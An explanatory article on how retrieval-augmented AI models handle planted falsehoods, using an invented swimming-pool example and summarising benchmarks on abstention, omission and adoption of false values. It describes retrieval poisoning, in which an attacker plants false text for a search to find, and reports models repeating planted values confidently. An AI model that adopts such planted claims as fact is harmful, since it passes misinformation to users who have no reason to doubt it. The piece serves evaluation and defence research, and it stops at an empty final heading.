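# How AI models fail when retrieved text contains planted falsehoods: abstaining, leaving the fact out, and repeating the false value

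## Answering from retrieved text and the ways it can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the prompt, the text from which a language model produces its answer. Assistants that search the web work this way, as do many that answer from a company's files. RAG lets a model answer questions about events after its training and records that were never public. It also gives anyone who can write or edit those documents some influence over the answer. Someone who wants to spread a false date or dosage may be able to do so without changing the model, just by posting it on a page that the search will find.

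Suppose a town is about to open a swimming pool in Mill Lane. The council's notice gives the opening date as 14 March, but somebody has planted a post on a local forum that gives it as 21 March. A resident asks an assistant when the pool opens and what it will offer. The council's notice is the authoritative source, meaning the document a competent reader would trust on the question, and 21 March is the planted value.

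### From question to answer

The name RAG comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and turned each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that stands for its content. A retriever turned the question into a vector as well and picked the handful of passages that matched it best. A generator, the language model proper, then wrote the answer with the question and the passages as its input. In one of their two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum over the retrieved passages z:

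p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor is the retriever's weight for a passage, which is higher when the two vectors match more closely. The second is the generator's probability for the answer, given that passage. Neither factor measures whether the passage is true. A forum post headed "When does the Mill Lane pool open?" could easily match the resident's question better than a page of prose from the council.

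Current systems have more steps and usually put all the chosen passages into a single prompt. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built one on the pattern common in industry. It first splits every document into chunks and indexes their vectors. The council's notice, for example, might become one chunk with the date and another with the prices. The retriever fetches the chunks closest to the question, a second model reranks them by relevance, and only the top ones go to the generator. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) describes web assistants that also write their own search queries and rank results by credibility and recency as well as by topic.

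Correct information can be lost at any of these steps, even without an attacker. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the chunking cut off the sentence in which a travel company introduced an online booking platform, and the model's answer was that the platform was "not specified".

Along with the passages, the prompt contains an instruction. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used a typical one: answer only from the supplied context, and otherwise reply "Not enough information". The reason for this restriction is that the model's own knowledge, meaning what it can answer without any document (papers call it parametric knowledge), stops at the end of its training and contains errors, whereas a user can open a document and check it. But the instruction also prevents the model from falling back on its own knowledge, so its answer can be no better than the supplied text. In the same paper,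 a small Llama model given true but off-topic passages declined every question, though it had answered most of them correctly without any passages.

Models depend on retrieved text to varying degrees. Wu, Wu and Zou found in their 2024 benchmark, *ClashEval*, that GPT-4 followed the document more often when the prompt demanded literal adherence than when it invited reasonable judgement. Lewis and colleagues' original system, which they had trained on question-and-answer pairs, correctly answered 11.8% of the questions in one set for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Those answers must have come at least partly from the generator's own knowledge.

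### Grounded and false

Engineers call the remedy for a model's faulty memory "grounding", but they use the word in two senses. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) uses it to mean supplying outside evidence, and warns that retrieval does not do this automatically, because documents can be stale, incomplete or adversarial. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark from Google, a grounded answer is one that is accurate with respect to the document in the prompt. The benchmark instructs models to use only that document, and its successor, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the instruction. "Faithful" usually means the same as "grounded" in this second sense.

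By that definition, "The pool opens on 21 March" is fully grounded in the forum post, whether or not the pool opens that day. A grounded answer is reliably true only if the text it relies on is correct.

An answer can be faithful to the retrieved text and still be wrong, even when nobody has planted a falsehood. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an insurance officer whose assistant wrongly reports that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater. If the exclusion clause never reached the prompt, the model answered faithfully from incomplete text, and the fault lies in retrieval. If the clause was in the prompt and the model contradicted it, the fault lies in generation. The book proposes two scores to distinguish these faults, one for whether the passages contained what the answer needed and one for whether they support the answer given. When both scores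 are good but the answer is still marked wrong, the book attributes the error to the reference answer or the judge, and a person reviews the case.

A planted value is an example of that last case. When both pool documents are in the prompt, the notice contains the information needed for the answer and the forum post supports "21 March". So both scores are good even though the answer is false, and neither the reference answer nor the judge is wrong.

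### Conflicts, and falsehoods without one

The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes conflicts between a document and the model's own knowledge from conflicts among documents. It adds a third kind, conflict within the model, whose answers may change when the user rephrases the question. A planted value can produce either of the first two kinds or neither, and the case where it produces neither needs a separate name.

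No fixed rule determines whether a model should follow a document that contradicts what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that match should follow a document that reports the result, but an attacker who forges such a report wants the model to follow it too. This kind of conflict is unlikely in the pool example, because a model is unlikely to have learned the opening date of a small-town pool in training.

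When the notice and the forum post appear in the same prompt, there is a conflict between documents. The model can compare them, but a discrepancy alone does not prove that anyone has lied. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) lists misinformation as one of six types of such conflict, which also include differences in time and granularity. An earlier council notice, issued before a delay, might give 7 March, and a leaflet might give "mid-March". Both would be honest even though they differ from the current notice.

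Suppose the search returns only the forum post. Then 21 March is an uncontested falsehood, meaning that no document in the prompt contradicts it. The model's own knowledge might contradict a falsehood about a famous fact, but not this one about the pool, and a careful human who had only that page would probably give the same wrong date. With only one source, the model has nothing to compare, though doubting who wrote the post or searching again might help. Adopting a lone falsehood is therefore different from adopting one when the council's notice is also in the prompt, and it would be a mistake to combine the two in one error rate.

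Researchers first tested conflicts between retrieved text and a model's memorised answer by making small edits to short passages. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another name, so that one passage said the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. They sorted the replies into the original answer, the substitute and anything else. Models of the time often gave the memorised answer, in up to 75% of cases for one trained on news questions. The researchers considered this a fault because they wanted models to rely on the passage. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, by Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), attributed much of this behaviour to clumsy edits. They had ChatGPT write whole, coherent passages supporting a false answer. When every passage contradicted GPT-4's remembered answer,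 it kept that answer in 8.9% of the cases in which it took a side; with one passage for each side, it did so in 65.4%. In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues altered the answers in documents for 1,294 questions, by amounts from slight to absurd. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave up its own correct answer for the document's wrong one 61% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Opus did so 31% of the time. Both did this less often the further the altered value was from the truth. Within three years, researchers had gone from wanting models to follow the document to seeing this as a large part of the problem. These models have long been superseded, so their percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Fouilhé and colleagues have also since found that the wording of a question can shift the balance between remembered and retrieved answers by tens of percentage points.

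### Six answers to one question

The early tests distinguished few kinds of failure. Xie and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with "Uncertain" as the third option, and Wu and colleagues had one class for answers that matched neither the document nor the model's prior answer. An assistant that writes freely can fail in more ways. Suppose both documents are in the prompt and the resident has asked when the pool opens and what it will offer.

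| Outcome | A possible answer | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | "The pool opens on 14 March. It has six lanes and a café." | It asserts the true date. |
| Abstention | "There is not enough information to say when the pool opens." | It openly declines to commit. |
| Omission | "The new pool has six lanes, a café and step-free changing rooms." | It responds without declining, but the correct date, though available in the documents, does not appear. |
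| Adoption | "The pool opens on 21 March. It has six lanes and a café." | It asserts the planted value as true. |
| Naming both values | "The council gives 14 March, while a forum post gives 21 March." | It mentions the true and the planted date, whether or not it says which is right. |
| Other error | "The pool opens on 4 March." | It is wrong, and the wrong date is not the planted one. |

Abstention and omission both leave the resident without a date, but only an abstention tells the resident so. Someone who reads the omission may not notice the gap, and every sentence in it is true. The condition that the fact was available matters too. Had the council's notice never reached the prompt, the missing date would be a failure of retrieval. Leung and colleagues have a related category, the incomplete answer, which is correct and comes from the documents but misses critical details. Their classification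 leaves out adversarial inputs and faults in the documents themselves, so it stops short of the planted post. (An answer that gives 21 March lacks the true date as well. It counts as adoption, because a false date has taken the true one's place.)

Whether an abstention is a failure depends on the documents. It is a failure when the prompt includes the notice, since the notice settles the question, but it may be the best answer available when the prompt includes only the forum post. Leung and colleagues also record the opposite fault, "abstention failure", in which a model answers when it should have declined. In their example, the documents did not mention any fundraising by a company in December 2018, and the model asserted that there had been none.

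Some answers fit two rows of the table. "The council gives 14 March, but a later post corrects this to 21 March" names both values and adopts the false one. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) study documents that contradict a model's own knowledge. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, they call this kind of answer flagged adoption, and they call it silent adoption when the reader gets no hint of a conflict. The difference matters in practice because a resident who sees both dates can ring the council. Other overlaps come from how the labels are defined. Fasolino counts an answer as adopting when it contains the false value, so an answer that quotes 21 March and then declines to commit is labelled as both adopting and abstaining. Under the definitions in the table, it is an abstention because it does not assert the date.

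### One weakness or several

Abstention, omission and adoption may be degrees of one weakness, or they may have different causes. On the first view, the planted post makes the correct date less likely to appear in the answer. A slight effect makes the model leave the date out, a stronger one makes it decline to answer, and the strongest makes it give 21 March instead. If that is right, anything that weakens the post's effect should reduce all three failures, and a plain count of wrong answers would measure the problem well enough.

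On the second view, each failure has its own cause. A model might abstain because of something like a sufficiency check, a test of whether the documents contain enough to answer the question. It might repeat the false value because it lacks a conflict check, which compares a document's claim with other documents and the model's own knowledge, or a source-priority rule, such as an instruction to trust the council's notice over a forum post. Omission could depend less on the dispute than on how a model selects material for a long answer. Developers could build these functions into a system, but experiments would have to show whether anything in a model already performs them. If the causes differ, an instruction to decline more readily won't fix the answer about lanes and changing rooms.

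If a change affects the rate of one failure but not another, that is evidence that the two have different causes. Suppose a developer adds the source-priority rule and adoption falls, but long answers leave out the date as often as before. A single weakness would not easily explain that result. The case for separate causes would be stronger if a second change did the reverse, reducing omission but not adoption. A change that moves two failures in opposite directions is also evidence, but it is harder to interpret because the shares of all outcomes add up to 100%. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 50 are correct, 40 adopt the false date and 10 abstain, and that after a new instruction the figures are 50, 15 and 35. The 25 additional abstentions may simply have replaced answers that adopted the false date, and a single weakness could still explain both failures if the instruction lowered the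 model's threshold for declining. Experimenters therefore have to record each outcome separately, including correct answers.

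## How the outcomes are measured, and what one score hides

Suppose two systems are each asked 100 questions about documents that contain planted false values, with the authoritative source also in the prompt. Both answer 60 correctly. On the other 40, the first system abstains 35 times and repeats the planted value 5 times, while the second abstains 5 times and repeats the planted value 35 times. Both score 60% because accuracy counts abstentions and false answers the same way. But a user who gets an abstention knows to look elsewhere, while a user who gets the planted value has no reason to doubt it.

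The table shows how these two systems score on the main alternative measures, assuming both answered all 100 questions correctly before anyone tampered with the documents.

| Measure | Formula | Abstaining system | Adopting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all questions | 60% | 60% |
| Fooled rate | questions answered correctly before tampering but not after ÷ questions answered correctly before tampering | 40% | 40% |
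| Adoption rate | answers asserting the planted value ÷ all questions | 5% | 35% |
| Abstention rate | abstentions ÷ all questions | 35% | 5% |
| False abstention rate | abstentions on answerable questions ÷ answerable questions | 35% | 5% |
| Accuracy when answering | correct answers ÷ questions not abstained on | 92% | 63% |
| Share of errors that are not refusals | wrong answers other than refusals ÷ all incorrect responses | 12.5% | 87.5% |

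### What each measure counts

The fooled rate, which Fasolino uses, leaves out questions that the system would have got wrong anyway. That makes it a better measure of an attack's damage than accuracy, but it still gives the same score to a system that stops answering and one that repeats the falsehood, because it counts both as fooled.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, isolate adoption with what they call the misleading rate:

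misleading rate = questions in K whose answer matches the planted value and not the true one ÷ all questions in K

The misleading rate is measured over K, the set of questions that the model answers correctly without any documents. Abstentions and other errors do not raise it. Among seven commercial models on a trivia dataset, telling models to trust the documents even when they seemed mistaken raised the misleading rate by an average of 12.2 percentage points, compared with telling them they could use their own knowledge. Accuracy on unaltered documents differed by 0.1 points, so a developer who tested only on those would have seen no reason to prefer either instruction.

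Restricting the count to K excludes facts that the model never learned. The opening date of the Mill Lane pool could never enter the misleading rate, although private and local facts like this are a main reason for using retrieval. K also varies between models. Of the same 1,000 Chinese medical questions, K included 911 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 368 for Mistral-7B, so comparing their rates partly means comparing different questions.

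Adoption alone can also mislead, since a system that never answers never adopts anything. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, tested policies for deciding which claims a team of AI agents may store in a common memory. A separate model then answered questions from that memory alone, and adoption was the share of questions on which it asserted the false value. Policies that discounted repeated claims kept adoption between 0.11 and 0.18. But the answering model gave the true value in only 0.13 to 0.17 of the cases where there was one, because the policies had also kept most true claims out of the memory. When a Llama model judged each claim instead, adoption was slightly higher, at 0.22, but the answering model gave the true value in 0.78 of those cases.

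"Abstention rate" has two meanings in the literature. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark on Arctic science, it is the share of all questions on which a model abstains, so a high rate can reflect justified or unjustified abstentions. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), it covers only questions that call for abstention, so a high rate is good. That paper uses a separate "over-abstention rate" for answerable questions. Other papers call the narrower abstention rate "abstention recall", and the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) pairs it with "abstention precision", the share of a model's abstentions that were right.

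Real models can resemble the two imaginary systems. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 had an average accuracy of 0.81 and an abstention recall of 0.46. Tulu 3, a version of Llama, had an average accuracy of 0.79 and an abstention recall of 0.67.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, turns the narrower abstention rate around and counts the answers that a model should have withheld:

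answer rate when the model should abstain = answers given ÷ questions on which it should abstain

The benchmark counts abstention as the right response both when the passages lack the answer and when one of them supports a false answer and none gives the true one. Even a correct answer counts as a failure in those conditions, because Setiawan is testing whether the model notices unreliable evidence. With an explicit instruction to abstain, three small models still answered 41.6% of the questions that came with a misleading passage. If the planted values in the opening example had been uncontested, the abstaining system would have failed on 65 questions and the adopting system on 95, although each got 60 right.

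A model could reach a perfect 0% on this measure by never answering. Setiawan therefore adds a measure of false abstention:

false abstention cost = abstentions ÷ questions that the model has shown it can answer

The denominator includes only questions the model answered correctly from supportive passages, so declining a question it could not have answered does not count against it. A model that always abstained would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on this one.

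### A tampering experiment

Fasolino's study shows that these measures can behave differently on the same set of answers. It tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to run on a laptop. The documents were evidence sentences from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and ten passages that Fasolino wrote because the FEVER sentences were often too terse. For each question, a retriever picked three passages, and a script altered some of them before they reached the model. One rule swapped names, for example placing the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. Another changed numbers, and a third inserted negations, so that Barack Obama "was never the 44th President". The combinations of 49 question slots, three rules, three requested levels of tampering and three random draws gave 1,323 answers. Four control conditions of 147 answers each brought the total to 1,911.

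The rules often found nothing to change. When Fasolino requested edits to all three passages, the number rule managed them in only 6% of cases. The results are therefore sorted by how many passages the script really altered:

| Passages altered | Answers | Fooled rate | Abstention rate | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 31.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 34.8% | 10.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 46.0% | 23.5% |
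| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 62.9% | 15.2% |

Between two and three altered passages, adoption of the false value fell while abstention kept rising. Fasolino attributes this to models refusing to answer, rather than committing to an answer, once the whole context was corrupt. The fooled rate alone hides this change because it rises with every altered passage, which suggests that the falsehood becomes more persuasive.

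That explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the rows contain different mixtures of edits. Based on Fasolino's success rates, negations made up about half of the answers with three altered passages. The model hardly ever repeated an inserted negation, so negations must account for some of the fall in adoption. For name swaps alone, adoption still dropped from 38% to 14%. For number swaps, it rose to 100%, but on only about nine answers.

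The rows also contain different questions, so the rise in abstention from 31.3% to 62.9% can't be attributed to tampering alone. With no passage altered, the model abstained on 31.3% of answers in the table, compared with 12.2% in a control condition that used clean passages for every question. Passages with nothing to edit may also have contained less information for answering the question.

The software found abstentions by searching for seven phrases, such as "not enough information" and "unclear", and 57.6% of the answers that Fasolino counted as adopting the false value also declined to commit. Under the stricter definition of adoption, these answers are abstentions. If that share were the same at every level, the peak adoption rate would fall from 23.5% to about 10% under the stricter definition.

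The fooled rates were 40.1% for name swaps, 37.4% for number swaps and 26.6% for negations, but these figures are too uncertain to rank. Adoption rates did show a difference, at 15.2% of answers for both name swaps and number swaps but 1.1% for negations. The 1.1% is a lower bound, because the software looked for an explicit negating word and could miss a denial phrased without one.

#### Measures that Fasolino withdrew

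The study replaces an earlier version whose baseline was faulty. For a share p of the three passages, the earlier script set the number to corrupt at max(1, ⌊3p⌋). This is never zero, so the supposedly clean condition contained one corrupted passage. Fasolino withdrew that baseline, the ranking of the three rules, and a headline fall in accuracy from 77.9% to 43.5%. That fall had combined the effect of the attack with a difference between two experimental arms.

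Another withdrawn claim concerned "unsupported" answers. The earlier version labelled an answer unsupported if it shared too few words with the passages:

|Wₐ ∩ W_d| ÷ |Wₐ| < 0.3

Here Wₐ is the set of words in the answer and W_d the set of words in the passages that the model received. Those passages included the corrupted ones, so an answer that copied a planted value looked well supported. The calculation also counted every abstention as supported. As tampering made the model abstain more, the unsupported rate fell from 28.9% to 12.2%, but most of this apparent improvement came from the model answering less. When abstentions are excluded, the rate fell only from 33.1% to 25.4%, and not steadily.

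#### The controls and their limits

With clean passages, the model answered 77.6% of questions correctly. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly and never abstained. Retrieval made it slightly less accurate, mainly on questions for which the search missed the relevant passage. Asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, the model named the San Francisco 49ers without documents but replied "Not enough information" with them. The two conditions needed different instructions, so the six-point gap is an approximate measure of retrieval's effect.

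In the control with off-topic passages, the model refused every question, even though nobody had tampered with the passages. A high abstention rate therefore doesn't show that a model has detected tampering, and Fasolino weakened an earlier suggestion that abstention could serve as an easy warning of it. The passages lacked the answers, so the refusals are consistent with the model checking whether it had enough information to answer.

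The study tested one small model on 37 distinct questions (12 of the 49 slots were repeats), always with three passages. The questions covered well-known subjects, and the edits were crude enough to produce "Madrid, Germany". Nobody compared the automatic labels with human judgement. The fooled rate of 72.0% has a 95% interval of 51.5% to 92.0%. The study is too narrow to apply its percentages to other systems, but it does establish that the fooled rate can rise without a rise in adoption.

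### How grading rules decide the result

A person or a program has to assign each answer to an outcome before anyone can compute a rate. *MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that store facts from earlier conversations and retrieve them later. Its grading rubric comes from *HaluMem* (2025), a benchmark for such systems. A judge model compares each response with a reference answer and a list of key facts, then labels it "Correct", "Hallucination" or "Omission".

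Under this rubric, a response is an omission if it leaves out any required element or says "don't know" when the key facts contain the answer. A response that both omits and fabricates something is labeled "Hallucination".

The rubric would count both "There is not enough information to say when the pool opens" and "The new pool has six lanes, a café and step-free changing rooms" as omissions for the pool question. It separates the two systems from the opening example, with 35 omissions for one and 35 hallucinations for the other, but it could not separate the abstaining system from one that left the fact out 35 times without saying so. Ha and colleagues report an omission rate of 24.17% for their system, which does not show how often a user would have known that something was missing.

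The priority rule is sensible for an answer that gives 21 March. But under the same rule, an answer with an invented ticket price and no opening date counts only as a hallucination, so the missing date isn't counted. The "hallucination" category also doesn't separate planted values from other wrong ones.

HaluMem's "Correct" label includes some abstentions, because 828 of its 3,467 questions ask about things the conversation never mentioned, and the correct response to these is "unknown". Many of its omissions occur because the memory system never stored the fact. The model didn't receive the evidence in those cases, so they aren't omissions in the stricter sense.

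For other benchmarks in the same paper, Ha and colleagues used a judge with only two labels, correct and wrong. They instructed it to mark "Not answerable" wrong whenever the reference contains a specific answer. Abstaining on such a question therefore scores the same as repeating the planted value, and the two systems tie again at 60%.

*MedMemoryBench* (2026), a healthcare benchmark, separates refusals from other errors by matching keywords. Its hallucination rate, the last measure in the table above, is a share of errors, not of questions, so it can make an accurate system look bad. A system that made two errors in 100 answers, both false statements, would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

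#### Answers that name both values

Measures differ on whether a model has adopted a planted date of 21 March if it answers, "The council gives 14 March, while a forum post gives 21 March," and 14 March is true. Zhou and colleagues' misleading rate does not count this as adoption, because the answer also matches the true value. Fasolino's software would count it, because the answer contains the planted value. Setiawan labels an answer an "echo" if it equals or contains the planted name, a "correct override" if it matches the true answer, and a hallucination otherwise, so an answer with both names would probably be an echo. When Li and colleagues grade the claims that agents store, a hedge that cites a false source does not count as false. The HaluMem rubric penalises contradictions of the key facts but has no rule for a false value attributed to its source, so the grade depends on the judge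 model.

Simple word matching can also count a wrong answer as correct. Fasolino's original correctness test looked for a keyword from the true answer, so "Madrid, not Paris" passed because it contains "Paris". The revised test ignores keywords that the model's answer negates.

Zhou and colleagues checked their matching software against human labels on 450 outputs. The software was good at identifying adoption of the planted value. Of the 150 outputs it marked as adoptions, people agreed on 143 and labeled four as hedges. But of the 150 outputs it matched to neither the correct nor the planted value, people labeled 71 as hedges, nine as correct answers and six as adoptions, so treating them all as "other errors" would have been wrong more than half the time.

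*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for systems that act as well as write. An agent that cancels a flight has not abstained, whatever doubts it expresses, because the user has lost the seat.

### What a score rewards

Grading rules also affect how developers build models. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models keep stating falsehoods confidently partly because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. They want to change how the most influential benchmarks are scored, which they think would help more than adding hallucination tests.

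Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, sets out the arithmetic. Let a correct answer earn R_c, a wrong one R_w and an abstention R_a. A model that has probability p of being right expects p·R_c + (1 − p)·R_w from answering. Answering pays better than abstaining when

p > (R_a − R_w) ÷ (R_c − R_w)

Ordinary accuracy gives 1 point for a correct answer (R_c = 1) and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. The confidence threshold for answering is therefore zero, and any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses one point, the threshold is one half. If it loses two, the model should answer only when it is more than two-thirds sure.

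With a one-point penalty, the abstaining system in the opening example scores 60 − 5 = 55 and the adopting system 60 − 35 = 25. With a two-point penalty, the scores are 50 and −10. Ravikumar applied the same rule to published results for 2024 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-4o ranked second of eight models in accuracy but fell to sixth with a one-point penalty, just below Claude 3 Haiku, which had declined to answer three-quarters of the questions. With a two-point penalty, o1-preview, the most accurate model, dropped to fifth. A model that never answered would have scored zero and beaten all eight at both settings.

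Liu and colleagues avoid rewarding blanket refusal by testing agents on pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should complete one task and decline the other, and it earns credit only if it gets both right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability q succeeds on a pair with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. The same design would suit planted values. One prompt would contain the council's notice, and the model should answer it. The other would contain only an unreliable post, and the model should decline to answer.

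Some evidence suggests that scoring changes how models behave, but it is not conclusive. Ravikumar cites a finding from AbstentionBench that training models to reason reduced their abstention by 24% on average, and attributes such drops to training that rewards only answers. The figure comes from two pairs of models, and other differences in training could have contributed. Re-scoring old results changes the models' ranking without changing their behaviour.

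Penalties for wrong answers may also do little about planted values. The threshold applies to the model's own confidence in its answer, so a penalty should discourage low-confidence guesses. But a fluent document that states a false date may make the model confident enough to repeat it. Such a penalty could therefore reduce other errors without reducing adoption. It also doesn't address omission. Ravikumar restricts the proposal to questions with discrete answers, because a long text has no single point at which the model either answers or abstains. For example, a description of the new pool that leaves out the opening date contains neither a wrong answer to penalise nor an abstention to reward.

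## Experiments with a single false passage

Two experiments from 2026 tested uncontested falsehoods, which a model can check only against its own knowledge. One varied the evidence while keeping the questions fixed, to find out whether models treat false evidence as they treat missing evidence. The other used the same false passage with different instructions.

### Missing evidence and false evidence

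Setiawan took 500 questions from each of two public datasets. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, and most of them turn on one fact. HotpotQA questions combine facts from two Wikipedia passages. The benchmark, called GRAB-RAG, presents each question with five passages under four conditions:

- Supportive: all five are passages that support the true answer, with repeats where a question has fewer than five.
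- Degraded: three support the true answer, and two are distractors, meaning passages that the search ranked highly but that lack the answer.
- Missing: all five are distractors.
- Misleading: four are distractors, and the fifth is a supporting passage in which a program has replaced the true answer with a false one.

A model should answer in the first two conditions and abstain in the last two.

To make a false passage, the program replaced every mention of the answer with something of the same type. In a passage about the singer of "I'm gonna run away from you", it changed Tami Lynn to Anne Archer but kept the birth year and birthplace. It shifted years by 10, 20 or 30, and other numbers by 10% to 30%. The program dropped any question if it found no clean replacement, which left 202 from Natural Questions and 330 from HotpotQA. Setiawan read 200 of the altered passages and judged 26 of them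 broken, including one in which the Republic of Indonesia's opponent was the Samuel Adams Brewery. Models answered slightly more often on the passages that passed this check than on the full set, so the broken ones did not cause the main result.

The three models were small enough to run on a home graphics card. Every reply had to contain a field set to "answer" or "abstain", so there was no need to search the text for phrases such as "not enough information". The table shows how often each model answered when explicitly told to abstain if the context lacked enough information.

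| Model | Natural Questions, evidence missing | Natural Questions, evidence false | HotpotQA, evidence missing | HotpotQA, evidence false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 1.0% | 43.1% | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0% | 74.3% | 0.9% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.0% | 71.3% | 0.0% | 19.4% |

The models almost never answered without evidence, but with one false passage among four distractors, Llama answered three-quarters of the Natural Questions items. The false passage reduced abstentions, whereas it should have caused some if abstaining were a milder form of adopting the false value. This makes it hard to explain both failures as one weakness of varying strength, although the prompts in these conditions never contained a true answer for the false value to displace.

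With the abstention instruction, the models gave 582 answers to misleading passages, according to counts reconstructed from Setiawan's percentages. Of these, 365 (63%) repeated the planted value, 20 (3%) gave the true answer from the model's own knowledge, and 197 were other errors. Without the instruction, they gave 841 answers, of which 489 repeated the planted value and 315 were other errors. The instruction reduced repetitions of the planted value by a quarter and other errors by more than a third, so it was somewhat less effective against errors that the passage supported.

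Models abstained much more often on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing one name may break the chain of facts in these questions, so that the model detects an inconsistency. But a HotpotQA question needs two supporting passages, and the misleading condition supplied only an altered version of one, along with four distractors. A simpler explanation is that a model could abstain because evidence was missing, without detecting the falsehood.

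### Sufficiency checks and conflict checks

Setiawan concludes that a model prompted to abstain checks whether the context is sufficient to answer the question, but doesn't check for conflicts. The prompt told the model to abstain if the context lacked enough information, and a passage that wrongly names Anne Archer as the singer has enough information to answer the question. This explanation fits the near-perfect abstention when evidence was missing and the refusals in Fasolino's off-topic control. It describes only the models' behaviour, since nobody examined what they computed before they answered.

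In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. They paired each multiple-choice question with a false statement and, in a separate condition, with a true statement about the wrong year, place or person. Both statements supported the same wrong option. For a question about California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, the out-of-scope statement would give the 2016 figure, and the false statement would assign that figure to 2015. On questions the models could answer without context, they chose the wrong option 29.3% of the time when given the out-of-scope statement and 75.4% of the time when given the false one.

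The researchers then told the models to use only context that applied to the question, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if nothing applied. Errors from out-of-scope statements fell to 15.1%, mainly because abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%. Errors from false statements fell only to 69.4%, partly because the instruction forbade the models from correcting those statements. A developer might well write such an instruction to keep an assistant's answers grounded, but it would do little against a planted value. The instruction also reduced correct answers from 98.7% to 91.3% when the context was true and applicable.

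Setiawan compared five policies to test whether a better procedure could catch false passages. The rates below are averages over the three models and two question sets. The false abstention rate covers questions the model answered correctly under the second policy, so it is zero for that policy in the supportive condition.

| Policy | Procedure | Answers to misleading passages | False abstention, supportive | False abstention, degraded |
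|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention rule | Answer from the context only | 58.2% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Explicit abstention | Abstain if the context lacks enough information | 41.6% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| Reasoned abstention | Reason step by step about sufficiency, then decide | 37.8% | 5.3% | 11.5% |
| Answer comparison | Answer again without passages, and abstain if the two answers disagree | 13.3% | 49.8% | 55.7% |
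| Passage comparison | Abstain if any passage contradicts the answer given without passages | 14.0% | 31.0% | 51.4% |

Step-by-step reasoning made little difference. The models reasoned for longer about whether the context was sufficient, which does not reveal whether a passage is false, and they became more likely to decline questions they could have answered.

The last two policies check for conflicts with the model's own knowledge. In the answer comparison, the software kept the passage-based answer if the model had no confident answer of its own. Otherwise, it made the model abstain if the word overlap between the two answers was too low. In the passage comparison, a separate language model judged whether each passage contradicted the model's own answer. Both policies cut the answer rate on misleading passages to about a third of its level under explicit abstention. They also affected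 the kinds of error differently from the abstention instruction. The answer comparison reduced adoptions from 365 to 97 (73%) and other errors from 197 to 79 (60%).

The answer comparison also made models decline half the questions they could have answered from supportive passages, because small models remember so little correctly that their unaided answers disagreed with true passages too. On the questions used in the misleading condition, their unaided answers were right only 12% of the time. Llama did best, with about 66 correct out of 202 on Natural Questions. There the comparison withdrew 129 answers based on false passages, so in at least 63 of those cases Llama's unaided answer was also wrong and simply differed from the false one in the passage.

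A further test on Llama supports this diagnosis. Setiawan compared the passage with the true answer instead of Llama's own guess, which no real system could do. False abstention in the supportive condition dropped from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the answer rate on misleading passages stayed about the same, at 6.9%. The comparison was therefore fairly accurate when it had a reliable reference, at least on supportive passages. In the degraded condition, it still made Llama decline 58.3% of the answerable questions, perhaps because it treated related distractors as contradictions. A check against memory also fails when the model remembers the same wrong answer that the attacker planted. Setiawan therefore presents both policies as diagnostic tests, not as defences ready for use.

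The benchmark sets a severe standard for abstention. A model could abstain on every altered passage only if it had a reason to suspect those passages that did not also apply to true ones. The results are therefore weak evidence that the models reasoned badly, but stronger evidence that the instruction "say so if you don't have enough information" protects much less against false evidence than against missing evidence.

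### The same false passage under different instructions

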